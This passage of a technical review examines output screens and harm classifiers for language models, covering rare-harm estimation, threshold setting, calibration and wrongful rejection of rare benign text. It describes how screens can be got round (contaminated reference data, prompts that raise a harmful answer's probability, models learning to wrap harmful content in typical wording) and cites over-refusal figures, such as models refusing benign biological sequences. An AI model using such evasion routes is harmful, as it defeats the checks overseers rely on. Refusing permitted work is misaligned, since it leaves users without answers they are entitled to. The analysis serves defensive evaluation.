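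The test was to predict which requests, among those the original model had refused 100 times in a row, it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation sorted these requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples, and better than importance sampling. The straight line it extrapolates is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere. The method also gives a rate without producing a sample of the original model's harmful answers. It could still measure a screened system by counting only the harmful answers that the screen accepts.

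### Bounds that cannot overstate the risk

Nazeri and colleagues replace estimation with a search. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and explore probable branches where the model's activations are close to a "harmful" direction. Whenever a branch becomes harmful, they add its probability to a running total. The search can miss harmful branches but never counts one twice, so the total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the direction is a poor guide.

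When given a request for the ingredients of an explosive, the search used only 1,000 generated tokens to prove that Llama 3.2 3B would give a harmful answer with a probability of at least 4 in 10 million at a temperature of 1. Plain sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of 5.2 percent. That is more than 100,000 times the lower limit, so the lower limit shows that a harmful answer is possible but gives little idea of how common it is.

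The search was limited to the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, so the harmful answers it found would also pass top-k truncation at those settings. This is direct evidence against relying on the deployed model's own ranking. In most of the experiments, however, "harmful" meant that the answer contained one of three listed words. The method also depends on a harmful beginning staying harmful whatever follows. That holds when harm is defined by a word list, but a false statement can be corrected in the next sentence.

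In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many answers a prompt will yield before the first unsafe one. If the answers are independent and one in 10,000 is unsafe, there is a 90 percent chance that the first 1,050 or so are all safe. Their method trains a model to predict such a number from the prompt alone, then corrects the predictions using a separate set of prompts. The guarantee holds for a stated share of prompts, such as 90 percent, so it can fail on the most dangerous ones. In testing a screen, the method would mainly help find prompts worth sampling heavily.

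### What a test set must contain

These methods can also correct a serious bias in tests of a screen. A steered model produces plenty of harmful text, but that text may not resemble the harm that the deployed model produces. Each harmful example should therefore carry its importance weight, w = p(y)/q(y):

$$\text{detection rate}\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i\,h(y_i)\,\mathbb 1[y_i\notin A]}{\sum_i w_i\,h(y_i)}.$$

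A steered model might produce 100 harmful answers, of which 80 are blunt instructions with a weight of 0.0001 each and 20 are hedged answers with a weight of 0.004 each. A screen that rejects all the blunt answers and none of the hedged ones catches 80 percent by count. Its weighted detection rate is 0.008/0.088, or about 9 percent, because hedged answers make up most of the deployed model's rare harmful outputs.

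A convincing test set would need:

- harmful completions from the deployed model, or weighted to represent it, with separate results for each of the three kinds of harm
- several wordings of each request, since rewording can change the harmful rate by orders of magnitude
- harmless completions to the same or similar prompts, so that the screen earns no credit for recognising where a text came from
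- rare harmless completions as well as common ones
- no overlap with the reference data

The sample of harmful outputs would also need to be large. Measuring a detection rate of about 50 percent to within five percentage points takes roughly 400 harmful examples of equal weight. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, collecting that many by plain sampling would take about four million draws.

### The nearest direct tests

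Few tests, if any, report both how many rare harmful completions the screen catches and how many rare benign ones it rejects. Emde and colleagues counted off-topic answers, Ganguly and colleagues' successes were with prompts and short posts, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* scored answers by which simulated model they came from.

The closest test of this screen is an experiment on images by Kalai and colleagues. They applied consensus sampling to three sources of pictures, all using the image model Janus-Pro-7B. One source hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in every picture, and the other two were ordinary. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts when allowed one attempt, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and none with four.

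With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12 percent. The zero abstentions were also partly luck. The two ordinary sources had identical distributions, so the method's formula gives an expected abstention rate of 50 percent with one attempt and about 6 percent with four. By the same reasoning, the method would reject a quarter of the ordinary pictures it drew. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. The harmful source was about as easy to detect as possible, because it gave its own picture a probability of one and the ordinary sources would almost never have produced that exact picture.

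A companion simulation with 64-bit strings illustrates the detection ceiling. Consensus sampling suppressed long hidden messages but had little effect on messages of one or two bits. Honest sources produce any given one-bit message half the time by chance, so nearly all of that "harm" was in outputs on which the sources agreed.

### More filtering and the harm that remains

Dutt and colleagues asked whether stronger filtering reduces harm to zero. They queried language models up to 64 times per prompt, with curated cybersecurity prompts and unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and used simple filters to choose an answer. One filter chose the answer with the lowest risk according to a list of keywords. Others added rules about length and confidence, or used some of the queries to set a risk threshold. The table gives the share of harmful answers with the keyword filter.

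| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Most of the improvement came early, but the harm rates were still falling at 64 queries, and the last increase in the query budget cut the 120B model's rate by a quarter. Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm levels off above zero, though four budgets (one of them 4 queries) are too few to establish that.

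If each answer from the smallest model had an independent 42 percent chance of being harmful, all 16 answers would be harmful for only about one in a million prompts. A filter that recognised harm could therefore nearly always choose a safe answer. The remaining 28 percent must come from harm that the filter failed to recognise, or from prompts to which almost every answer was harmful. Extra queries help little in either case. Abstaining would address the second problem, but these filters had to return one of the model's answers.

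The study also used keywords to classify answers as harmful. An answer counted as harmful if it contained signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or terms for exploiting software, unless it also contained a strong refusal. This rule could misclassify a harmless security tutorial and miss harmful answers written in plain words, so part of the apparent floor may come from the keyword rule. Harmful answers were also common in these tests, at 9 to 45 percent across all the filters. The published rates don't include how many good answers the filters discarded.

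The accompanying theory assumes that safety training is "support-preserving", meaning that every output the model could produce before training remains possible afterwards. Under this assumption, any filter with a fixed number of queries leaves a harmful rate above zero. That rate could keep shrinking as the number of queries grows, so the result doesn't imply a plateau. The assumption doesn't cover truncation, which makes some outputs impossible. A support-based screen can therefore eliminate some harmful outputs completely, but only those outside its allowed region.

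### Harmful text in the reference data

Contaminated reference data move harmful text inside that region, and a very small amount may be enough. Suppose a share c of the reference data is harmful text with distribution U, and the rest is benign text with distribution B. A reference model G that learned the data perfectly would satisfy

$$G(y)=(1-c)\,B(y)+c\,U(y)\ \ge\ c\,U(y),$$

so that

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\ \le\ \log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{U(y)}+\log_2\frac1c.$$

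Rarity in the data adds a penalty of log₂(1/c) bits for the whole completion, not for each token. VALID's medical reference set had about 200,000 examples, so 20 harmful ones would make c one in 10,000 and the penalty 13.3 bits. With k at 2, VALID allows 200 bits for a 100-token completion. A harmful text like those 20 would then pass unless the deployed model assigned it a vastly higher probability than U did. A small reference model would learn 20 examples imperfectly, so they should help such texts pass less than this calculation suggests.

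Even carefully collected reference data can be contaminated. Emde and colleagues trained their reference model partly on the deployed model's own answers, which is a sensible way to match its style. If one in 10,000 of the deployed model's answers is harmful, the reference data will contain harmful answers at about the same rate unless someone removes them.

Even one isolated harmful example can weaken a screen based on embeddings. T3's ball around an isolated reference text is large because the text's nearest neighbours are far away. In the earlier example with reference texts at 0, 1, 2 and 4 and k at 1, a new text at 12 lies outside every ball. Adding one harmful reference text at 9 creates a ball from 4 to 14, which covers the new text. T3's other statistics might still raise the new text's anomaly score, but the precision statistic no longer would.

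A designer might partly remedy this by splitting the training data in half, as Vyas and colleagues do, training a reference model on each half, and requiring a completion to pass under both models. A harmful text that occurs in only one half would then fail under the model trained on the other half, unless it resembled benign text. This would not help with harmful content that appears in both halves, such as a common medical myth.

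### Prompts that make harm likely

The screen's premise also fails if a prompt can make a rare harmful completion likely, as when a user lists bleach among the ingredients, and the screen measures rarity with the same model. Deliberate manipulation isn't necessary, since an ordinary rewording made harm about 200,000 times as likely in the xenophobia example.

Suppose an attacker's prompt achieves the same 200,000-fold increase for one particular harmful answer of 20 tokens. With k at 2, VALID allows that answer a log ratio of up to 40 bits. Before the increase, the deployed model gives the answer a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the reference model gives it 2⁻⁸⁰. The log ratio is then 30 bits, so the answer would pass, though the deployed model would write it only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The attacker's prompt adds 17.6 bits to the log ratio, because it raises the deployed model's probability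 while the reference model scores the answer without the prompt. The log ratio rises to 47.6 bits, and the screen rejects the answer.

If the reference model also received the prompt, the attack might raise that model's score for the answer too. An increase of 10 bits would lower the log ratio to 37.6, and the screen would accept an answer that the attack had made 200,000 times as likely.

However, ignoring the prompt does not protect against a harmful answer that is already likely under the reference model. If G instead gave the same 20-token answer a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the answer would pass under every prompt, even one that made the deployed model certain to write it.

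## How many rare benign outputs are lost, and where to set the threshold

Any finite set of reference data leaves out some harmless text, but a designer can estimate the gap before building the screen.

### What a finite sample leaves out

The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate, in the form given by *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), takes a single division:

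$$\text{chance that the next item is of a new kind}\approx\frac{\text{number of kinds that occur exactly once}}{\text{size of the sample}}.$$

Suppose a help desk has a log of 20 questions. Nine concern passwords, five concern refunds and three concern delivery times. The other three are about a screen reader, an invoice in Welsh and the account of a customer who has died. Three topics occur once, so the estimate is that about 3/20, or 15 percent, of future questions will be on topics the log doesn't contain.

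Twenty questions are far too few for a reliable figure, but the estimate improves quickly with more questions. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its bias shrinks in proportion to the sample size. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that with 10,000 examples, the true unseen share has less than a 2 percent chance of being more than two percentage points above its expected value.

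The estimate also works when there are many missing topics and each is tiny. Suppose 10,000 topics each account for one request in a million, so that together they make up 1 percent of all requests. A reference set of 200,000 examples would miss about 82 percent of these topics. It would contain about 1,640 of them exactly once, so the estimate is 1,640/200,000, or 0.82 percent, which matches the actual share of requests that concern the missing topics. Missing only 5 percent of the topics would require about three million examples.

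To use Good–Turing, we must first sort outputs into kinds. Almost every long completion in a dataset occurs exactly once, so if each distinct text counts as its own kind, the estimated unseen share is close to 100 percent. A screen that looked up exact texts would therefore reject nearly everything. Reference models and embeddings avoid this by generalising from similar examples, and may accept a topic that is absent from their data. The unseen share therefore warns of possible losses but does not predict the false rejection rate.

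### A million completions

An invented case shows what such losses can look like. Suppose a model writes a million completions, and the screen treats them as follows.

| Kind of completion | Number | Share rejected | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common benign | 970,000 | 0.1% | 970 |
| Rare benign | 29,900 | 40% | 11,960 |
| Harmful | 100 | 80% | 80 |

The screen stops 80 harmful completions and 12,930 benign ones, or about 162 benign ones for each harmful one. It rejects 1.3 percent of benign completions overall, but two in five of the rare ones. Rare benign completions make up 3 percent of all benign output and more than 92 percent of the wrongful rejections. People who ask ordinary questions would hardly notice the screen, but it might make the service unusable for people whose work or language is unusual.

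A designer therefore needs to report the false rejection rate separately for common and rare outputs, but an ordinary test sample contains too few rare ones to estimate their rate precisely. A random sample of 1,000 benign completions would contain about 30 rare ones. If the screen rejected 12 of those, the true rate could plausibly be from 25 to 58 percent. Collecting 1,000 rare benign completions would narrow the uncertainty to about three percentage points either way.

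The designer also has to define "rare" without using the screen's own score, for instance by topic counts, dialect or the user's profession. If they sort completions by that score, the screen will reject every completion in the lowest group simply because it rejects low scores.

### Who loses answers

The best measurements come from filters for training data. Developers often filter web text before training a language model on it, and some of their filters keep text that is typical under a small reference model. These filters apply much the same test as the screen, but the evidence is indirect because they remove training documents rather than answers.

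Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a mostly English corpus that was 13.4 percent code. One filter scored each document by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a reference model predicts the text, and discarded the half with scores furthest from the median. The table compares training on the remaining half with training on a random half, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

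| Training text | Average over all abilities | Symbolic problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| Half with typical perplexity | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The filter raised the average score by about two-fifths but lowered the score for symbolic problems by about as much, a drop that the average alone would hide. Seo and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of small but useful portions of the data, such as mathematics and code.

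Seo and colleagues also tested a faster filter based on how common a document's words are. When they added Chinese text equal to 1 percent of the English corpus, nearly all of it landed among the 10 percent of documents that the filter ranked as most unusual. When the Chinese text reached 20 percent, the filter flagged it at about the same rate as random selection would. The share of Turkish text flagged fell from 50 percent to 20 percent over the same range. Seo and colleagues regard a very small amount of Chinese as noise because a model cannot learn the language from it. That is reasonable for training data, but people who ask a model questions in Chinese still need answers.

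Dialects fare badly too. Studies of toxicity detectors in 2019 and of a word blocklist in 2021 found a bias against African American Language. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in mainstream White English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language documents. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is largely in mainstream English. A designer evidently can't predict which groups a filter will disadvantage just by looking at its reference data.

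Some of this difference may reflect junk text rather than dialect, because an automatic classifier selected the documents. When native speakers checked its selections in another corpus, they found dialect features in only 23 percent of the highest-confidence texts. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names. The dialect's scarcity in web data is also a problem. According to the same classifier, it appears in about 0.007 percent of documents in RedPajama, a large collection of training text. A random sample of 40,000 documents, the size of T3's reference set, would include about three that contain the dialect.

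The same study offers some evidence about creative writing, since 12 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep tweets than hip-hop lyrics. Filters might keep a story in an invented dialect even less often than the lyrics, because its wording is deliberately improbable.

Benign outputs are also lost in specialist work. VALID lost many correct answers to medical exam questions, and models with no separate screen can also refuse many harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to assess biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 percent of toxins and 37.6 percent of benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent of toxins and only 6.6 percent of benign sequences. A model can therefore refuse most toxins without refusing many benign sequences.

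Good–Turing does not account for new facts, because it assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample. Last year's logs cannot contain a medicine approved last month, so its name will be improbable in every sentence, including a correct warning about its side effects. The sample can also lack a format. One filter that Seo and colleagues examined was trained mainly on questions and answers as examples of good text, and it gave some well-formed news-style text a zero percent chance of being good.

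### Setting the threshold

Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful completion than to reject a benign one. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, place the best cut-off at the score where blocking and passing are equally useful. Let h be the share of completions that are harmful, and let f_H(t) and f_B(t) describe how common a score t is among harmful and benign completions. If releasing a harmful completion costs R times as much as rejecting a benign one, the designer should reject a completion when

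$$\frac{f_H(t)}{f_B(t)}>\frac{1-h}{h}\cdot\frac1R.$$

If one completion in 10,000 is harmful and R is 1,000, the right-hand side is about 10, so the screen should reject only scores that are at least ten times as common among harmful completions as among benign ones. If one completion in 1,000 were harmful, it should reject scores that are at least as common among harmful completions as among benign ones.

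The designer can't estimate f_H from the reference data, so choosing a good setting requires at least some harmful examples. Suppose tests on such examples gave the following results for three settings of the screen, the middle one being the setting used for the million completions.

| Setting | Common benign rejected | Rare benign rejected | Harmful stopped | Extra benign lost per extra harmful one stopped |
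|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 97 | 1,495 | 50 | 32 |
| Middle | 970 | 11,960 | 80 | 378 |
| Strict | 19,400 | 23,920 | 95 | 2,026 |

The last column compares each setting with the one before it, and the loose setting with no screen. Each stricter setting loses more benign outputs per additional harmful completion blocked, so the strict setting makes sense only if R is above 2,026. The best setting also depends on how common harmful completions are, if the screen's rejection rates stay the same.

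| Harmful completions per million | R = 100 | R = 500 | R = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No screen | Loose | Middle |
| 100 | Loose | Middle | Strict |
| 1,000 | Middle | Strict | Strict |

A safer model therefore justifies a looser screen. If training cuts the rate of harmful completions from 100 per million to 10 and the designer keeps the same threshold, the screen will reject as many benign completions as before but prevent only a tenth as much harm.

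These calculations treat all benign completions as equally valuable. A person with an unusual question may have nowhere else to ask it, so the designer can give rare benign completions more weight. If losing a rare one counts five times as much as losing a common one, moving from the loose setting to the middle one loses the equivalent of about 1,770 common completions for each harmful one stopped. With R at 500, the best setting then changes from middle to loose.

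Ball and Haupt also prove that, under mild conditions, the whole system is least useful at a well-chosen cut-off, because the filter's decision is least certain there. Training a model to avoid rejection can make this worse, since the model may learn to write text that just passes. Ball and Haupt instead reward a model for keeping its scores far from the cut-off on either side. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, this reduced harmfulness in all four models they tested, without a statistically significant loss of helpfulness in the main results.

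The method is riskier with a support-based screen. A model would learn to write more typical text, and could learn to put harmful content into ordinary wording. The reward also favours clearly unacceptable completions, because the filter can easily stop them. The model would therefore depend on the filter remaining in place.

### Calibrating on held-out data

The simplest way to calibrate the threshold is to score 1,000 fresh benign completions and set it where ten of them fail. The screen should then wrongly reject about 1 percent of similar benign text. Conformal risk control adds a guarantee to this kind of procedure, and the guarantee can cover harm as well as wrongful rejections.

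*CORA* (2026) uses it to limit harmful actions by software that operates a phone. For a screen, let L_i(τ) be 1 if calibration completion i is harmful and the threshold τ would release it, and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\right)\le\alpha,$$

where n is the number of calibration completions and α is the highest acceptable rate of released harm. The expected rate for the next completion is then at most α. *CARE* (2026), which applies conformal methods to medical summaries, states the main condition, called exchangeability. In effect, the new completion must be like another draw from the source of the calibration set.

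This guarantee is of little use for rare events. Suppose n is 999 and α is 1 percent, so the rule allows up to nine harmful releases. The model in the example writes one harmful completion in 10,000, so there is a 90 percent chance that the calibration set contains none. The rule would then release everything. The guarantee of at most 1 percent harm would hold, but it would also hold without a screen.

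Because of the added 1 in the formula, α cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), even with no harmful releases in the calibration set. The middle setting releases 20 harmful completions per million. Certifying that rate would take at least 49,999 calibration completions with no harmful releases among them. A screen with exactly that rate would achieve this only 37 percent of the time.

The designer could instead calibrate on harmful examples alone. With 99 of them, setting the threshold so that no more than 19 pass the screen keeps the expected miss rate to at most 20 percent. But this guarantee holds only for new harmful outputs from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't cover unforeseen harm, which the screen is meant to catch.

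Guarantees can also depend on a flawed definition of harm. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a text claim by claim and, when a guard model flags a claim, goes back and generates it again. It then computes an upper limit on the remaining risk. With 1,000 calibration texts that the guard scores as perfectly safe, the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 0.3 percent, which is 30 times the harmful rate in the example before any screening. The limit also applies only to risk as the guard estimates it, so harmful text that the guard wrongly scores as safe counts as safe.

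*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses calibration for a purpose closer to preserving benign answers. It first calculates how many answers a model must draw to keep the risk that none is correct low, and abstains if that number exceeds a cap. It then sets a filter that discards unreliable answers while limiting the risk of discarding correct ones. The method kept both risks within the chosen limits on three sets of questions with five language models, though these experiments tested whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful.

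A designer could similarly limit the rejection rate for benign completions, but a limit on the average rate can still allow large losses in a small group. To limit the loss for speakers of a dialect, the designer needs a separate calibration set of completions in that dialect, and the floor for that group is 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of that set.

### Drawing again and widening the data

Sampling again can recover a benign answer if the first one was rejected by chance. If each answer to a rare request has an independent 40 percent chance of rejection, five attempts all fail about 1 percent of the time. But if the screen rejects every answer to 40 percent of rare requests because it doesn't cover the subject, more attempts recover none of them. Extra attempts roughly halved VALID's false rejections, which puts it between these extremes.

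The answer that passes may also be worse. Resampling until an answer passes favours typical text, so a request for a poem in dialect may produce one in standard English, and a question about a new medicine may get advice about an old one. The system would record both as successes, so a test of resampling has to check whether the released answer does what the user asked, as well as whether the system gave an answer.

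Adding reference data addresses the cause more directly. Seo and colleagues calculated word frequencies from the original corpus mixed with an equal proportion of extra code. The resulting model's score on symbolic problems rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and its average rose from 9.20 to 9.48, but its score on language understanding fell from 10.31 to 8.97. The extra computation took about ten minutes.

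The larger drawback for a screen is that new data can bring harmful text inside the allowed region. Suppose broader data cut the rejection of rare benign completions from 40 to 20 percent, but also cut detection from 80 to 70 percent. In the million completions, this would restore 5,980 benign ones and release ten more harmful ones. The change is worth making if R is below 598. A designer can improve this tradeoff by adding selected data, such as verified answers in a neglected specialty, rather than a general crawl of the web.

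### A harm classifier as a second stage

A screen can send the outputs it rejects to a harm classifier and block only those that the classifier also flags. The designer can then set a stricter threshold, because a false alarm by the screen alone adds some computing time but doesn't block the answer.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the arithmetic for two detectors used in sequence. If their errors are independent, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false alarm rates. In the second row of the table, the screen uses its strict setting, and the classifier catches 90 percent of harmful completions and flags 5 percent of benign ones. In the third row, the classifier performs worse on unfamiliar text, catching only half the harmful completions and flagging 30 percent of the rare benign ones.

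| Arrangement | Harmful stopped | Benign lost |
|---|---|---|
| Middle setting, no classifier | 80 | 12,930 |
| Strict setting, independent classifier | about 86 | 2,166 |
| Strict setting, classifier weak on unfamiliar text | about 48 | 8,146 |

With independent errors, the combination is better on both counts. With the weaker classifier, it still saves many benign completions but lets through more than half the harm. A new kind of harm that the screen catches may also be missing from the classifier's training data, so the classifier may clear it. For the most serious risks, a designer could send cases to a person when the classifier's score is inconclusive.

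Several recent audits suggest that classifiers perform poorly on text from minorities. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The other two guards showed similar gaps. Annotators would have kept 91.3 percent of the content the guards flagged.

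The figures overstate the everyday error rate because the comparison between groups used only sentences that at least one word list or toxicity filter had already flagged. Two students judged 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed. The surrounding text may also explain some differences between groups. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9 percent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but a list of sexual terms matched 99.3 percent of those sentences.

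Filters can both flag harmless text and miss harmful text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safeguards of image generators with prompts in five varieties of English. One text filter flagged harmless prompts in African American English too often, while OpenAI's moderation system missed harmful ones. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a classifier flagged 39 to 62 percent of harmless contrast cases in every language tested and missed 19 to 54 percent of implicit hate. These cases were designed to be difficult, but a first-stage filter would pass similar ones on to the next stage.

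Two stages work best when they rely on different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activations and needs very little compute. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model. The errors of the probe and the separate model were more independent than those of two separate language models, and together they were more robust than either alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also describes using probes as a first stage, before a classifier that needs more compute.

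During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. For a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 sent to the second stage and 500 refused. The strict screen in the example would send about 43,000. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7 percent more computation.

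Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. No attacker found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This evidence is much stronger than any for a support-based screen, but it covers one narrow group of harms that the developers defined in advance.

The 0.05 percent figure is also an average, and it includes correct refusals. Cunningham and colleagues set all the classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They mention that the probe still flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but don't say how often. The equal rates on ordinary conversations therefore didn't show a difference that affected scientists, much as the 1.3 percent average doesn't show the loss of rare completions in the invented case.

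### Error rates of current classifiers

Error rates on published benchmarks are much higher. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham, 2026) describes a small classifier that checks a response as the model writes it. With the same decision rule for every benchmark, the classifier had the following rates on three sets of responses.

| Benchmark | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
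| WildGuardTest | 69.9% | 4.9% |
| XSTest-Response | 93.6% | 5.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 92.1% | 27.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. When the researchers reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they judged that 19.4 percent involved benchmark mistakes and 18.1 percent involved policy differences. Other classifiers make different trade-offs. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 classifiers and found that Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

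The gap between 0.05 percent in production and 5 percent or more on a benchmark comes largely from the choice of benign text. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often two text classifiers blocked harmful requests than benign ones. The difference was 87 percentage points for the first classifier and 80 for the second when the benign requests were ordinary, but only 22 and 71 when they were chosen to be difficult. The harmful requests were the same in both cases, so the first classifier must have blocked about 65 percentage points more of the difficult benign requests than of the ordinary ones, and the second about 9 points more.

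A fair comparison between a support-based screen and a classifier therefore has to test both on the same benign text and count ordinary, difficult and rare cases separately. For T3, the closest comparison is on OR-Bench, where a small Llama Guard model missed fewer toxic prompts than T3 at the same false rejection rate. But the benign prompts in that test were ones that merely sounded dangerous. A classifier should seldom reject text that is rare without sounding dangerous, such as advice on tuning a hurdy-gurdy, while a support-based screen should reject it often.

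Lenin and colleagues tried to reduce false rejections by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe in the training data. This halved the false rejection rate but lowered the detection rate by 17 percentage points, because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. They then paired every safe response with a harmful one that answered the same prompt in similar words, so that the classifier had to learn the difference. Together with other changes, this removed 38 percent of the original false rejections and raised overall accuracy. A support-based screen can also begin to accept harmful text on a sensitive topic when its designer adds safe text on that topic, but it can't use harmful counterparts to learn the difference because it learns only from acceptable examples.
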